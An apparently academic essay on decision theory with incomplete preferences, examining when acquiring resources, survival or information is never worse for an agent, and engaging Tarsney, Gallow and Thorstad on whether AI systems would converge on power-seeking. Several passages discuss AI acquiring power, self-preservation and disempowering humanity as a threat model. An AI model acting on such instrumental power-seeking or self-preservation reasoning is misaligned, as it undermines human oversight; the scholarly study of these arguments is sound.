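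With the land, a utility function strictly favours acquiring exactly when it ranks the library first. If ties between buildings never occur, the probability of that ranking is 1/3. In the remaining 2/3 of cases, the agent is indifferent and acquires half the time, so the total probability of acquiring is 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3.

Under interiority, the agent acquires with probability 1 (Proposition 2). Let d be a best lottery in D. Since d is in the interior of A, A also contains every lottery close enough to d. Unless the utility function is flat, one of these is better than d, because the agent can move a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. For example, without the lawyer, the council's best choice on u₁ gives the clinic 50 per cent and the other buildings 25 per cent each. Moving one percentage point from the library to the clinic adds 0.01 × (10 − 4) = 0.06 to expected utility,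 and the lawyer makes the resulting lottery attainable.

For an agent with a set of admissible utility functions, the best attainable value does not fall under any of them if inclusion holds, and it rises under every one that is not constant if interiority holds. Neither result involves randomness.

Interiority is hard to satisfy because a lottery in the interior of A must give every outcome some chance. If a council can already guarantee a clinic, or guarantee that no library gets built, then D contains a lottery that gives some outcome no chance, and no resource can satisfy interiority.

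### The converse

We can also use the separating line to prove the converse. Suppose A is closed and convex, and acquisition is never worse for any utility function. Then D must lie within A. Otherwise, some lottery d in D would lie outside A, and a line would separate d from A. Under the corresponding utility function, d would be better than everything in A, so u(D) ≥ u(d) > u(A), and acquisition would be worse. Inclusion is therefore both sufficient and necessary when the set of utility functions is unrestricted.

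Losing a single lottery is enough to make acquisition worse for some utility function. Suppose the council already has permission to build the hall and must surrender it before the lawyer can make a fresh application. D is then just the hall corner, and A is the triangle of lotteries that give each building at least 10 per cent. Acquisition raises the best attainable value from 6 to 9 on both u₁ and u₂, but lowers it from 10 to 8 on a function that assigns 10 to the hall and 0 to the other buildings. That function is not in the council's admissible set, so acquisition is never worse for this council, even though A does not contain D.

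The converse also needs A to be convex. Suppose that after declining, the council must let a fair coin decide between the clinic and the library, and that after acquiring, it may choose either building but can't randomise. The coin toss is not in A, so inclusion fails. Yet acquiring is no worse under any utility function, because the higher of two utilities is never below their average. In the drawing, D is the midpoint of the right side and A is the two corners at its ends. If A is finite, the general condition is that D lies within the set of A's members and all their mixtures.

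Hamze Bajgiran and Echenique explain that Dekel and colleagues made a similar idea their key axiom, namely that an agent is indifferent between a set of lotteries and the same set with all mixtures added. The axiom is reasonable for an agent with one utility function, since a mixture is never better than the best lottery in it. It is less obvious for the divided council, because the coin toss is worth 7 on both utility functions and neither building is worth that much on both.

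### Gallow's result about single acts

A result in Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* seems to contradict all this. Gallow imagines an instrumentally rational AI called Sia, whose desires we know nothing about. Proposition 1 proves that if two acts have different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires make the first more rational for Sia, and infinitely many others make the second more rational.

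To prove this, suppose the two acts have different expected consequences. Some group of outcomes is then more likely under the first act, say by 0.1. If every outcome in the group has utility x and every other outcome has a lower utility y, the first act's expected utility is higher by 0.1 × (x − y). This holds for any x greater than y, so infinitely many utility functions rank the first act higher. Exchanging the acts shows that infinitely many also rank the second higher. This may seem to imply that acquiring can never be at least as good as declining on every utility function.

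The two results are compatible because Gallow compares single lotteries and Tarsney compares sets of lotteries from which the agent will later choose. The converse yields Gallow's conclusion when each set has only one member. One of these sets contains the other only if their lotteries are identical, so if the lotteries differ, some utility function favours the first and another favours the second. Accepting the land gives the council a set of lotteries, because the council still has to decide what to build. Some utility functions rank declining the land and building a clinic above accepting it and building a library. But no utility function ranks the first plan above every plan that accepts the land, because one of those plans also builds a clinic.

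One of Gallow's examples has the same structure. For every possible outcome, Sia has an act that is certain to bring it about, and she has one further act whose result is uncertain. For each certain act, some desires favour the uncertain act over it, but no desires favour the uncertain act over all the certain ones. In the triangle, the certain acts are the corners and the uncertain act is some other point, which is always a mixture of the corners.

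Disagreement remains about how to describe outcomes. Gallow calls this example a small-world decision because different acts can lead to the same outcome. In a grand-world decision, the description of an outcome includes which act Sia chose, so different acts never share an outcome. A clinic built after accepting the land and a clinic built after declining it become two different outcomes, and D no longer lies within A. Gallow proves that every available act in such a decision is uniquely best for infinitely many desires.

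Gallow thinks that real agents face grand-world decisions, because an agent may care about what it does as well as what results. For example, an AI that most wants to calculate the digits of π might not want to stop calculating to acquire resources. If outcomes are this fine-grained and every utility function over them is admissible, the converse implies that any acquisition is worse for some function. The basic result therefore applies only if the admissible functions ignore some of these distinctions.

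### Survival, information and all-purpose resources

Tarsney argues that inclusion and interiority cover several things, including survival, that writers on AI expect agents with very different goals to pursue. A destroyed agent makes no more choices, so its option set contains a single lottery. If, as Tarsney supposes, a surviving agent could get that same lottery by doing nothing, survival satisfies inclusion and usually interiority.

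Equating doing nothing with being dead is an idealisation. If a living person does nothing, the life insurer doesn't pay and the heirs don't inherit. Someone who cares only about getting the insurance money to their children can lose an option by surviving. Gallow gives a simpler exception, a version of Sia whose only goal is to end its own existence.

Free information is a better example. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent who maximises expected utility never does worse, on average, by looking at free evidence before choosing. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) traces the argument back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a neglected paper Hosiasson published in 1931.

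Suppose the ground under the council's plot is equally likely to be firm or soft. A clinic built on soft ground collapses and leaves the plot empty, which is worth 0. The hall is safe on either. A free survey would reveal which kind of ground it is. With the survey, the council has four plans:

| If firm | If soft | Expected utility on u₁ | Expected utility on u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | Clinic | 5 | 2 |
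| Hall | Hall | 6 | 6 |
| Clinic | Hall | 8 | 5 |
| Hall | Clinic | 3 | 3 |

The first two plans ignore the survey, so they yield the same lotteries the council could have had without it. The survey therefore adds options and removes none. The best attainable value rises from 6 to 8 under u₁ and stays at 6 under u₂, where the best plan is to build the hall whatever the survey finds.

One source of information refines another if it makes every distinction the other makes, and perhaps more. Nishimura and Ok note that economists routinely treat this ordering as a unanimous preference for information. An agent with the finer source can ignore the extra distinctions, so its options again include every option it would have with the other source.

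The agent must be able to ignore what it learns. If the law required the council to build a clinic whenever the survey found firm ground and a hall otherwise, only the third plan would remain, and u₂ would fall from 6 to 5. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) proves a similar result for people with imprecise probabilities who judge each act by its lowest expected payoff. Free information can make them worse off if they have to act on it, but not if they can disregard it.

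*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists other conditions for Good's theorem. The agent's initial probabilities must add up to one, the agent must carry out its plans, and its acts must not alter the probabilities of the states it is uncertain about. The last condition often fails in games. For example, a company that spies on a rival's plans may find that the rival expected this and changed them.

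Gallow describes a case in which Sia, who now wants only paperclips, would give up paperclips to avoid learning something. Programmers who can predict Sia perfectly have given it 100 paperclips if they foresaw that it would later hand one back, and none otherwise. If Sia learns what they predicted, it won't hand one back, because that would only lose it a paperclip. The programmers will have foreseen this, so Sia can expect to end up with nothing. Sia can instead give up 90 paperclips to remain ignorant. Gallow supposes that Sia follows evidential decision theory and picks the act it would be gladdest to learn it had chosen. An ignorant Sia then hands one back, because doing so indicates that it received the 100, and ends up with 9. The best plan would be to keep the 90 and still hand one back, for a total of 99, but Sia can't rely on its informed later self to follow that plan, so it gives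 up the 90.

All-purpose resources such as money, energy and computing power are the most important examples for acquisition, but Tarsney admits that they fit less securely. A resource satisfies interiority if it raises an agent's chance of success at anything it tries, as the planning lawyer does. But few resources help with everything. Extra computing power does nothing for someone who cares only about whether it rains tomorrow, so at best it satisfies inclusion. Even inclusion needs something like free disposal, and people who have been rich can't always go back to being treated as if they never were.

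### Is the result trivial?

Gallow thinks claims of this kind are easy to prove only because they have so little content. If power means the ability to pursue one's ends with no downside, then power is useful by definition. But birthday candles and the ability to dance the Macarena are useful in the same sense if they come with no downside, and nobody concludes from this that a superintelligent AI will probably seek them.

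In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) makes a related objection to theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who define power as an agent's average ability to achieve goals. Thorstad finds it unsurprising that agents would seek power in this sense. The theorems are just as compatible with an agent that wants to be well placed to benefit humanity, save the whales or drink green tea.

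Tarsney replies that Gallow's definition of power refers to the agent's ends, so an observer who doesn't know those ends can't tell what would count as power. Inclusion and interiority refer only to which lotteries are available. Tarsney accepts that the two propositions are elementary but thinks they are still informative. They bring survival, information and resources under one explanation, and they imply that an agent may give something up or take a risk to reach a larger option set. Tarsney also concedes that real choices rarely if ever satisfy either relation, since most acts close off some options. But Good's theorem is still worth knowing, even though getting information almost always means giving something up too.

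This reply is stronger for interiority than for inclusion. Candles that can be thrown away satisfy inclusion as well as money does, so inclusion can't explain why we should expect agents to seek money and not candles. Interiority can, because candles improve very few prospects, while a truly all-purpose resource improves the prospects on every utility function that isn't flat. But interiority is also the relation that real resources satisfy least often, which is a problem for Tarsney's argument. The converse is harder to dismiss as trivial, since it shows that when A is convex, no condition weaker than inclusion guarantees that extra options are never worse for any possible utility function.

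Gallow and Thorstad add that a thing can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Gallow would find a billion dollars useful but will not try to become a billionaire, because that would take too much time. Money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad also cares about fairness and other people's welfare, and so would not rob a bank even with no risk of being caught. Inclusion fails in both cases, since every outcome of acquiring the money also contains the time spent getting it or the robbery.

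## Which utility functions must be excluded for resource gains to dominate

Most real acquisitions remove at least one of the agent's options, and then declining is usually better under some conceivable utility function. But the agent may not have that function. Acquiring the resource can still dominate if the admissible set excludes every function under which declining is better, provided there is a good reason to exclude them.

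### Ten dollars or twelve

Suppose someone can have either 10 dollars for sure or 12 dollars for sure. The option sets are {10} and {12}, and neither contains the other. A utility function is monotone, or non-decreasing, if a larger sum never has less utility than a smaller one. Every monotone function ranks 12 at least as high as 10, but a function that peaks at 10 ranks 12 lower. For example, a monk whose vow allows no more than 10 dollars might have the utility function u(x) = −|x − 10|, under which 10 dollars has utility 0 and 12 dollars has utility −2.

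Excluding every non-monotone function removes the monk's function, but it also removes functions that this choice doesn't require us to exclude, such as one that dips at 11 dollars and recovers by 12.

Some monotone functions assign the same utility to both sums. Someone who needs 20 dollars for a train ticket, and has no other use for money, gains nothing from either. If the set contains such a function, only the weak form of the maximality rule can require taking the 12 dollars.

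Restricting the set to functions that always rise with money removes these ties, but they can return if the set also includes the limits of those functions. For example, a function might value each dollar after the tenth at 1/10, 1/100 or 1/1,000 of an earlier dollar. All such functions rank $12 above $10, but in the limit the later dollars are worth nothing and the two sums tie. Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, shows that the representation of Dubra and colleagues typically includes functions that tie two lotteries even though the agent strictly prefers one. Evren obtains a set without such functions by dropping the requirement that weak preferences hold in the limit.

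### Free disposal instead of an exclusion

Suppose the person can throw money away without consequences. Taking the 12 dollars then makes every sum from 0 to 12 available, including 10, so inclusion holds. The monk can take the 12, discard two dollars and have utility 0, the same as after taking the 10, so there is no need to exclude the monk's function.

Free disposal and monotonicity do the same work. For someone who can discard money, holding x dollars is worth the highest utility that u reaches at any sum up to x:

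u\*(x) = the maximum of u(y) over all y ≤ x.

This new function never falls, because a larger x only adds sums to choose from. The monk's u\* rises until 10 dollars and is flat after that. If u is already monotone, discarding never helps, so u\* is the same as u. Free disposal therefore makes every utility function monotone instead of excluding the ones that aren't.

The two assumptions need different evidence because free disposal concerns the agent's circumstances and monotonicity concerns its preferences. Free disposal would fail if a tax office counted the 12 dollars as income, or if the monk's vow also forbade him from ever holding them.

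In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) imagines people choosing principles of justice for their society without knowing their own aims or social position. These people assume that they want more "primary goods", such as liberty, opportunity and wealth. Rawls concedes that some of them may turn out not to want more, for religious or other reasons, but thinks the assumption is still rational because "they are not compelled to accept more if they do not wish to".

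In *Rawls's Instrumentalism*, Piper recounts two objections from 1973. Adina Schwartz argued that the assumption would help create a society based on a preference for more wealth, which someone who discovered she was a socialist could not accept. Thomas Nagel argued that it favours individualistic aims over ideas of the good life that depend on relationships between people. Free disposal doesn't answer either objection. A socialist who gives her own money away still has to live in a society where everyone else is pursuing it.

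### First-order stochastic dominance

Resources often change the odds of an outcome instead of guaranteeing it. First-order stochastic dominance, the test that favoured the right envelope, can also compare lotteries over money. One lottery dominates another if it is at least as likely to pay t or more for every sum t, and more likely for some t. An even chance of 8 or 20 dollars dominates 8 dollars for sure, because both are certain to pay at least 8 dollars and only the first can pay 20.

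This relation is exactly agreement among all non-decreasing utility functions: a lottery that dominates another has at least as high an expected utility on every one of them, and no other pair of different lotteries has this property. To see why, list the possible sums in order as x₀, x₁, …, xₙ. Expected utility is then

u(x₀) + [u(x₁) − u(x₀)] × P(at least x₁) + … + [u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)] × P(at least xₙ).

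For a non-decreasing function, no bracket is negative, so raising any of the probabilities can't lower the total. Conversely, suppose one lottery is less likely than another to pay at least t. The function that assigns 1 to every sum of t or more and 0 to every smaller sum is non-decreasing, and it gives the second lottery a higher expected utility.

Now suppose someone with 8 dollars can swap them for an even chance of 0 or 20:

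| | 8 for sure | Even chance of 0 or 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least 8 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Chance of at least 20 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Expected utility, u(x) = x | 8 | 10 |
| Expected utility, u(x) = √x | 2.83 | 2.24 |

Neither lottery dominates the other. The gamble has the higher mean, so a linear utility function favours it, but the square root function favours keeping the 8 dollars. If the set contains both functions, the maximality rule permits either choice.

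Free disposal gives the same verdicts on lotteries. Someone with an even chance of $8 or $20 can guarantee exactly $8 by discarding $12 if they win $20. A person who can discard money and toss coins can turn a lottery into any lottery that it dominates, but into no others, because discarding never raises the chance of reaching a given sum. For example, they can't turn an even chance of $0 or $20 into a certain $8.

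The result also holds for outcomes other than money, as long as all the utility functions rank those outcomes in the same order. *Unambiguous Efficiency of Random Allocations* (2024) considers a planner who knows how a person ranks some objects but not how strong the preferences are. The planner can still compare two lotteries over the objects by stochastic dominance exactly when all utility functions with that ranking agree on them. The council's two functions rank the clinic and the library in opposite orders, so there is no common scale on which "at least as good" could replace "at least 8 dollars".

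### The general test

For any admissible set, lottery p dominates lottery q when

Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) × u(xᵢ) > 0 for every u in the set,

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities that the two lotteries give to outcome xᵢ. Replacing > with ≥ gives the test for "never worse". Swapping the 8 dollars for the gamble changes the probabilities of 0, 8 and 20 dollars by +½, −1 and +½. The linear function gives 0 − 8 + 10 = 2, and the square root gives 0 − 2.83 + 2.24 = −0.59, so the swap fails the test.

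With a finite set of functions, the test is one inequality for each function. An infinite set can sometimes be reduced to a finite list of inequalities. For example, with non-decreasing functions over three sums, it is enough to check the chance of getting at least the middle sum and the chance of getting the top one.

Mosler (1991), in *Multiattribute utility functions, partial information on coefficients, and efficient choice*, applies the test to people with several aims whose relative weights are only partly known. Suppose a charity is building a well and a school, and its utility is *a* if the well is finished plus *b* if the school is finished. Acquiring a lorry would raise the chance of finishing the well from 50 to 80 per cent, but its driver must come from the school project, which would lower the chance of finishing the school from 60 to 40 per cent. The lorry changes expected utility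 by 0.3*a* − 0.2*b*. This is negative if the school matters twice as much as the well, so acquiring the lorry does not dominate when all positive weights are admissible.

If we also know that the charity would rather finish only the well than only the school, then a is greater than b, the change is at least 0.1a, and every remaining utility function favours the lorry. Mosler recommends collecting such facts one at a time and deleting dominated options after each. People find these inequalities much easier to supply than exact weights, which they may lack the time, willingness or ability to give.

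### What happens when the set shrinks

We can plot the effect of removing utility functions in two dimensions. For lotteries over 0, 8 and 20 dollars, let s be the change in the chance of getting at least 8 dollars and t the change in the chance of getting at least 20. Swapping the certain 8 dollars for the gamble corresponds to the point (s, t) = (−½, +½). The change in expected utility is a·s + b·t, where a is now the value of going from 0 to 8 dollars and b is the value of going from 8 to 20.

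Each utility function therefore defines a line through the origin, and the changes acceptable under that function lie on one side of it. The changes acceptable under every function lie in the overlap of these half-planes. For the set of all non-decreasing functions, the overlap is the quadrant where neither s nor t is negative. Removing a function from the set enlarges the overlap or leaves it the same, because a change acceptable under every function in the set is still acceptable under all those that remain.

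This holds for strict dominance and for "never worse", but not for weak dominance, as with the signing bonus that mattered only under u₁.

One common restriction allows only risk-averse functions, for which each extra dollar is worth no more than the one before. The step from 8 to 20 dollars covers 12 dollars and the step from 0 to 8 covers 8, so b can be at most 1.5 times a. The overlap now includes some points where t is negative, so a better chance of reaching 8 dollars can make up for a worse chance of reaching 20.

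One option second-order stochastically dominates another when its expected utility is at least as high under every non-decreasing, risk-averse utility function. Suppose someone faces an even chance of 0 or 20 dollars and can acquire an insurance contract that leaves them with 11 dollars either way. The contract doesn't dominate in the first-order sense, because it gives up the chance of 20. But it does dominate in the second-order sense, because 10 dollars for sure is at least as good as a gamble that averages 10 under any risk-averse function, and 11 dollars is at least as good as 10 under any non-decreasing one.

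Risk aversion alone does not rank the certain 8 dollars against the gamble, because the linear function counts as a limiting case of risk aversion and gives the gamble higher expected utility. Suppose we also exclude every function less risk-averse than the square root. Under the square root function, the gamble is worth the same as 5 dollars for sure, and it is worth even less under more risk-averse functions. Keeping the 8 dollars is better under every remaining function, so declining the gamble is now required, even though its mean is higher by 2. Under ordinary second-order dominance, a lottery never dominates one with a higher mean, but *A Characterization of the n-th Degree Bounded Stochastic Dominance* (2022) finds that it can once the set has a minimum level of risk aversion. Narrowing the set therefore ranks more pairs of options, but the ranking does not always favour acquiring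 resources.

In this choice, a function ranks the gamble above declining exactly when b is greater than a. If we exclude every function with b ≤ a, acquiring the gamble is required, and if we exclude every function with b ≥ a, declining is required. Since anyone can produce dominance in a single choice this way, an exclusion needs a justification that doesn't depend on the result it produces.

### Excluding extreme functions

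A few strange utility functions can prevent dominance even when almost everyone would prefer the same option. Leshno and Levy (2002), in *Preferred by "All" and Preferred by "Most" Decision Makers*, compare one dollar for sure with a 99 per cent chance of a million dollars and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. They doubt that anyone would take the dollar. But a risk-averse function that rises with money up to one dollar and is flat after that favours the dollar, giving it a utility of 1 and the gamble an expected utility of 0.99.

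Compared with the certain dollar, the gamble lowers the chance of getting the first dollar by 0.01 and raises the chance of getting each of the next 999,999 by 0.99. The certain dollar can therefore have higher expected utility only if the first dollar adds about 99 million times as much utility as the average later one. Leshno and Levy's remedy, almost stochastic dominance, excludes utility functions that put extreme weight on the small range where the otherwise better lottery does worse.

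They admit that the cut-off is subjective and suggest finding it by experiment. An experimenter could raise the top prize of a gamble until, say, 95 per cent of people chose the gamble, and then calculate the cut-off from that prize.

The exclusion is more contentious in their other main example. Stocks return 12 per cent a year with probability 0.9 and 5 per cent otherwise, while bonds return 7 or 9 per cent. The chance that stocks finish ahead approaches certainty as the number of years grows. Yet stocks never dominate bonds, because stocks that return 5 per cent every year finish behind even the worst run of bonds. The economist Paul Samuelson had shown that investors with constant relative risk aversion, a standard type of utility function, prefer bonds over any number of years if they prefer them over one. Leshno and Levy regard such investors as extreme. Excluding them settles a long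 dispute between academics and financial advisers in the advisers' favour, but only for people who already accept the exclusion.

It can also be hard to tell which functions a condition excludes. *Revisiting Almost Second-Degree Stochastic Dominance* gives a counterexample to Leshno and Levy's main theorem about risk-averse functions and then gives a corrected condition.

### What can justify an exclusion

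The agent's past choices are the most direct evidence about its utility function. *Decision Making under Uncertainty when Preference Information is Incomplete* (2011) keeps every utility function consistent with known preferences between lotteries and with general traits such as risk aversion, and shows how to compute good decisions from those functions. If a person has a single hidden utility function u, choosing lottery p over lottery q shows that u(p) ≥ u(q) and rules out every function that violates this inequality.

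But a choice reveals much less if the agent's preferences are incomplete and not merely unknown, a distinction that Carlier and Dana (2012) also draw in *Pareto optima and equilibria when preferences are incompletely known*. Under the maximality rule, an agent may take p even when one of its functions favours q, so someone who takes 12 dollars over 10 may still have the monk's function among others, and even many such choices don't rule it out. The agent's report that it prefers the 12 would be better evidence, provided it may also report incomparability, as Benavoli and colleagues propose. Choices also reveal little about sums far outside the range they cover, because a function can rise steadily up to a million dollars and then fall.

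A developer who has rewarded an AI system for earning money could argue that training justifies excluding utility functions that give money negative value, because none would have survived it. But Tarsney examines an argument for AI risk with the premise that training a highly capable system doesn't guarantee any particular final goals, including an aversion to power. By the same reasoning, training doesn't guarantee the absence of such an aversion, which weakens the developer's argument. Some theorems about power-seeking assume that an agent maximises a sum of rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less, as is usual in reinforcement learning. Tarsney thinks that results with such specific assumptions can give only limited support to a claim about a wide range of goals.

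Tarsney's own exclusion is much smaller and covers only functions that give every outcome the same utility. A system with such a function has no goals and hardly counts as an agent, so the exclusion follows from what "agent" means and doesn't favour any outcome over another.

Defining "resource" is less helpful. If we define a resource as something an agent is never worse off for having, the definition is open to Gallow's complaint about "power" and doesn't settle whether money is a resource for the monk.

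A more common mistake is to check each of an agent's goals separately. A utility function over outcomes has to reflect all of them together, including the concern for fairness that keeps Thorstad from robbing a bank. Excluding the functions that rank robbing the bank below not robbing it amounts to claiming that the agent doesn't mind the robbery. Thorstad argues that people who predict that AI systems will disempower humanity to gain power must likewise show that the systems would find this acceptable.

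Rawls's treatment of envy is a better model for defending an exclusion. An envious person may be unhappy with two more dollars if the neighbours get five. Rawls first derives principles of justice assuming that nobody is envious, then asks whether a society run on those principles would make people strongly envious. If it would, he has to reconsider the assumption.

### Resources useful only for some goals

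Many resources serve some of an agent's goals but not others. Free fertiliser, for instance, helps a gardener grow food but has no value under a utility function that values only music. The strict form of the rule would require the gardener to accept the fertiliser only if the music function were excluded, and the only reason to exclude that function is that it gives no value to fertiliser.

Trade can remove the need to exclude the music function. If the gardener can sell the fertiliser and buy concert tickets, accepting the fertiliser is strictly better on that function too. Money is an all-purpose resource largely because other people will exchange things for it, so banknotes would be nearly useless to someone alone on an island.

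An exclusion is harder to defend when a resource helps one goal and harms another. A road into a quiet valley brings trade and noise, and residents who value both income and quiet may be unable to say how much of one is worth how much of the other. Free disposal doesn't help, because they can't restore the quiet by not using the road. Excluding every utility function that gives great weight to quiet would make the road dominate, but the residents would then be acting as if they knew how to weigh income against quiet.

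## One plan that suits every utility function, or a different plan for each

The maximality rule may permit an agent to decline a resource even if acquiring it can lead to higher utility under every admissible function. The use that leads to higher utility may differ from one function to another, and the agent may be able to carry out only one of those uses.

### Apples and books

Suppose someone can have one apple and one book, or can instead have a coin that buys three apples or three books. The person has two admissible utility functions, one that counts apples (u₁) and one that counts books (u₂).

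| Plan | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Decline the coin | 1 | 1 |
| Take the coin and buy apples | 3 | 0 |
| Take the coin and buy books | 0 | 3 |

Taking the coin raises the best attainable value from 1 to 3 under both utility functions. But buying apples is worse than declining the coin under u₂, and buying books is worse than declining it under u₁. No plan dominates another, so maximality permits all three, and taking the coin is optional.

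It is easy to confuse two claims here:

- For every admissible function, some plan that takes the coin is better than declining.
- Some plan that takes the coin is better than declining for every admissible function.

The two claims differ only in the order of "every" and "some", but the first is true and the second is false. Similarly, every lock in a building may have a key that opens it even though no single key opens them all. Maximality requires acquisition only if every plan that declines is dominated. Different acquiring plans may dominate different declining plans, but each must be better than the plan it dominates on every admissible utility function. If the coin could also buy two apples and two books together, that purchase would dominate declining, and maximality would require taking the coin.

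Accepting the council's free strip of land is optional for the same reason. Building the clinic without the land is worth 10 on the first utility function and 4 on the second, and no plan that accepts the land is better on both. When acquiring a resource keeps every existing option open, at least one plan that acquires it is always permissible, but declining it may be permissible too.

Arguments about AI can go wrong in a similar way. The philosopher Nick Bostrom reasoned that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue anything that would help achieve a wide range of goals. Thorstad objects that an agent with several goals may not do so. The coin would help with either of the person's goals, but spending it on one means giving up the other.

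### E-admissibility

The philosopher Isaac Levi defends a stricter rule, which permits only E-admissible options. An option is E-admissible (E for "expectation") if it has the highest expected utility, alone or tied, on at least one admissible function. Levi applies the rule to unsettled utilities as well as unsettled probabilities. *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best* (2006) argues that exact utilities are extremely unrealistic, but that people are at least committed to sets of permissible utility functions.

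De Bock (2020), in *Archimedean Choice Functions*, writes the two rules as formulas that differ in the order of their quantifiers. Applied to utility functions, they are:

- An option is maximal if, for every alternative, there is an admissible function on which the option is at least as good as that alternative.
- An option is E-admissible if there is an admissible function on which the option is at least as good as every alternative.

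Every E-admissible option is therefore maximal in the strict sense. Troffaes points out that the two rules agree when there are only two options, so they can disagree about the coin only because there is a choice of what to buy with it.

Declining the coin is not best on u₁ or on u₂. It might still be best on some weighted average of them, so suppose that every function w × u₁ + (1 − w) × u₂ is also admissible, with w between 0 and 1. Kikuti, Cozman and Shirota Filho (2010), in *Sequential decision making with partially ordered preferences*, give a test for sets of probabilities that works equally well for these weights. Assume that an option is best, write one inequality for each alternative, and check whether anything in the set satisfies all the inequalities together. Declining is worth 1 whatever the weight, buying apples is worth 3w, and buying books is worth 3(1 − w). Declining is best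 only if

1 ≥ 3w, which requires w ≤ 1/3, and

1 ≥ 3(1 − w), which requires w ≥ 2/3.

Maximality permits declining because each inequality holds for some weight. No single weight satisfies both, however, so declining is not E-admissible, and E-admissibility requires the person to take the coin. Testing for E-admissibility is also quick, taking n such checks for n options, whereas maximality can take up to n² − n comparisons.

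E-admissibility requires acquisition exactly when acquiring resources raises the best attainable value on every admissible utility function. If it does, no declining plan is best on any function. If the value does not rise on some function, the declining plan that is best on that function remains E-admissible. This happens with the free land, since u₁ reaches 10 with or without it. So having a different acquiring plan for each function is enough for E-admissibility to require acquisition, but not for maximality to require it.

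Admitting weighted averages of the utility functions can change which options E-admissibility permits. Suppose declining yields two apples and two books, worth (2, 2). If only u₁ and u₂ are admissible, E-admissibility forbids declining, because on each function one of the purchases is worth 3 and declining is worth only 2. But on the equal average, declining is worth 2 and each purchase only 1.5, so admitting the averages makes declining permissible. Adding averages never changes the agent's preference between two options, so E-admissibility depends on more than those preferences.

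Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, in *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*, treat this sensitivity as an advantage. They prove that any two different sets of probabilities make different options permissible on some finite menu, so an agent's choices can reveal its whole set. The sensitivity is a disadvantage if the set of utility functions only represents preferences, because the preferences do not determine which of several equivalent sets to use. Admitting all the averages of the utility functions is a natural way to choose among those sets.

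### Tossing the coin before spending it

Now suppose the person may toss the coin before spending it, and buy apples on heads and books on tails. This plan has an expected utility of 1.5 on both functions, so it dominates declining, which has a utility of 1 on both. Maximality now requires taking the coin as well. A biased toss also works if the chance of apples is between 1/3 and 2/3, because the expected utility is then above 1 on each function.

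Lederman's Negative Dominance axiom rules out preferring the toss to declining it, because the person prefers neither three apples nor three books to one apple and one book. Anyone who accepts the axiom can therefore decline the toss.

The free planning lawyer is a more striking case, because this resource satisfies interiority and so raises the best attainable value on every function that is not flat. Compare four of the council's plans:

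| Plan | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Decline the lawyer, apply for the clinic | 7.5 | 6 |
| Accept the lawyer, apply for the clinic | 9 | 4.8 |
| Accept the lawyer, apply for the hall | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Accept the lawyer, apply for the library | 4.8 | 9 |

No single application made with the lawyer beats both 7.5 and 6, so if the council cannot randomise, maximality permits it to turn down free help that every non-flat utility function favours. If the council can draw lots, it can accept the lawyer and apply for the clinic with probability 0.7 and the library with probability 0.3. That plan is worth (7.74, 6.06), which dominates applying for the clinic without the lawyer.

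### When the two rules agree

*Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2003) reports a general result from Walley's 1991 book that maximality and E-admissibility permit exactly the same options if the agent can choose any mixture of its options and the set of probabilities is closed and convex. The result also holds for a set of utility functions over finitely many outcomes under the same conditions, provided that the set is also bounded, as sets of probabilities always are. The set of all weighted averages of u₁ and u₂ is closed, convex and bounded.

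An imaginary game between a buyer and a critic shows why. The buyer chooses p, the chance of buying apples, and wants to beat declining by as much as possible. The critic chooses the weight w on u₁ and wants to keep the buyer's margin small. The margin is

3pw + 3(1 − p)(1 − w) − 1.

If the critic chooses the weight first, the buyer can use a different plan for each utility function, making whichever purchase is better for that weight. The critic does best with w = ½, which limits the margin to 0.5.

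If the buyer chooses first, the buyer needs one plan for all the utility functions. Choosing p = ½ gives the buyer a margin of 0.5 whatever the critic does. John von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that it doesn't matter who chooses first in games like this, where both players can mix their choices and the margin is linear in each player's choice. The order can matter if the buyer can't randomise. A buyer who chooses first can then end up with a margin of −1, because the critic can respond to apples with w = 0 and to books with w = 1.

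The general proof follows the same steps. Suppose an option is not E-admissible. Then for every function the critic might choose, the buyer has a reply that beats the option. Because the set of functions is closed and bounded, the best reply's winning margin has a minimum above zero. By the minimax theorem, one mixture wins by at least that margin on every function, so it dominates the option. Conversely, an option that is best on some function cannot be dominated, even by a mixture, because the mixture's utility on that function is an average of utilities no higher than the option's. Seidenfeld and colleagues cite a closely related game theory result that David Pearce published in 1984: an act that is best under no probability distribution is strictly dominated by a mixture of the available acts.

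If an agent can randomise and its admissible set meets the conditions, both rules therefore require acquisition exactly when the best attainable value rises on every function in the set, including the averages. The lawyer passes this test, since the smallest gain is 0.15, on the equal average of u₁ and u₂. The coin fails it if declining yields two apples and two books. The best attainable value then rises on u₁ and u₂ but not on their equal average, and the toss at (1.5, 1.5) does not dominate (2, 2).

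Tarsney's agents can always randomise, so their option sets satisfy the condition on mixing. De Bock proves that, without mixing, the two rules agree on every finite menu only if the set of probabilities has a single member.

Schervish and colleagues also studied sets of probabilities that are not closed. They proved that the rules still agree if the set is open, meaning that it contains none of its boundary, and the options are all the mixtures of a finite list. If the set is open but the list is infinite, the rules can disagree. If the set contains only part of its boundary, they can disagree even when the options are just three and all their mixtures.

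The example with three options has three possible states. The safe option pays 0.2 in every state, and a gamble pays 1 in state 1 and nothing otherwise. The third option, g, has an expected payoff of 0.2 + p₂ − 2p₁, where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of states 1 and 2. In the set of probability distributions, p₁ is at most 1/3 and p₂ is at most 2p₁, so g never has a higher expected payoff than the safe option. The two tie when p₂ is exactly 2p₁, but the set includes such ties only where p₁ is above 0.2, which makes the gamble better than both. So g is never best, and E-admissibility rules it out.

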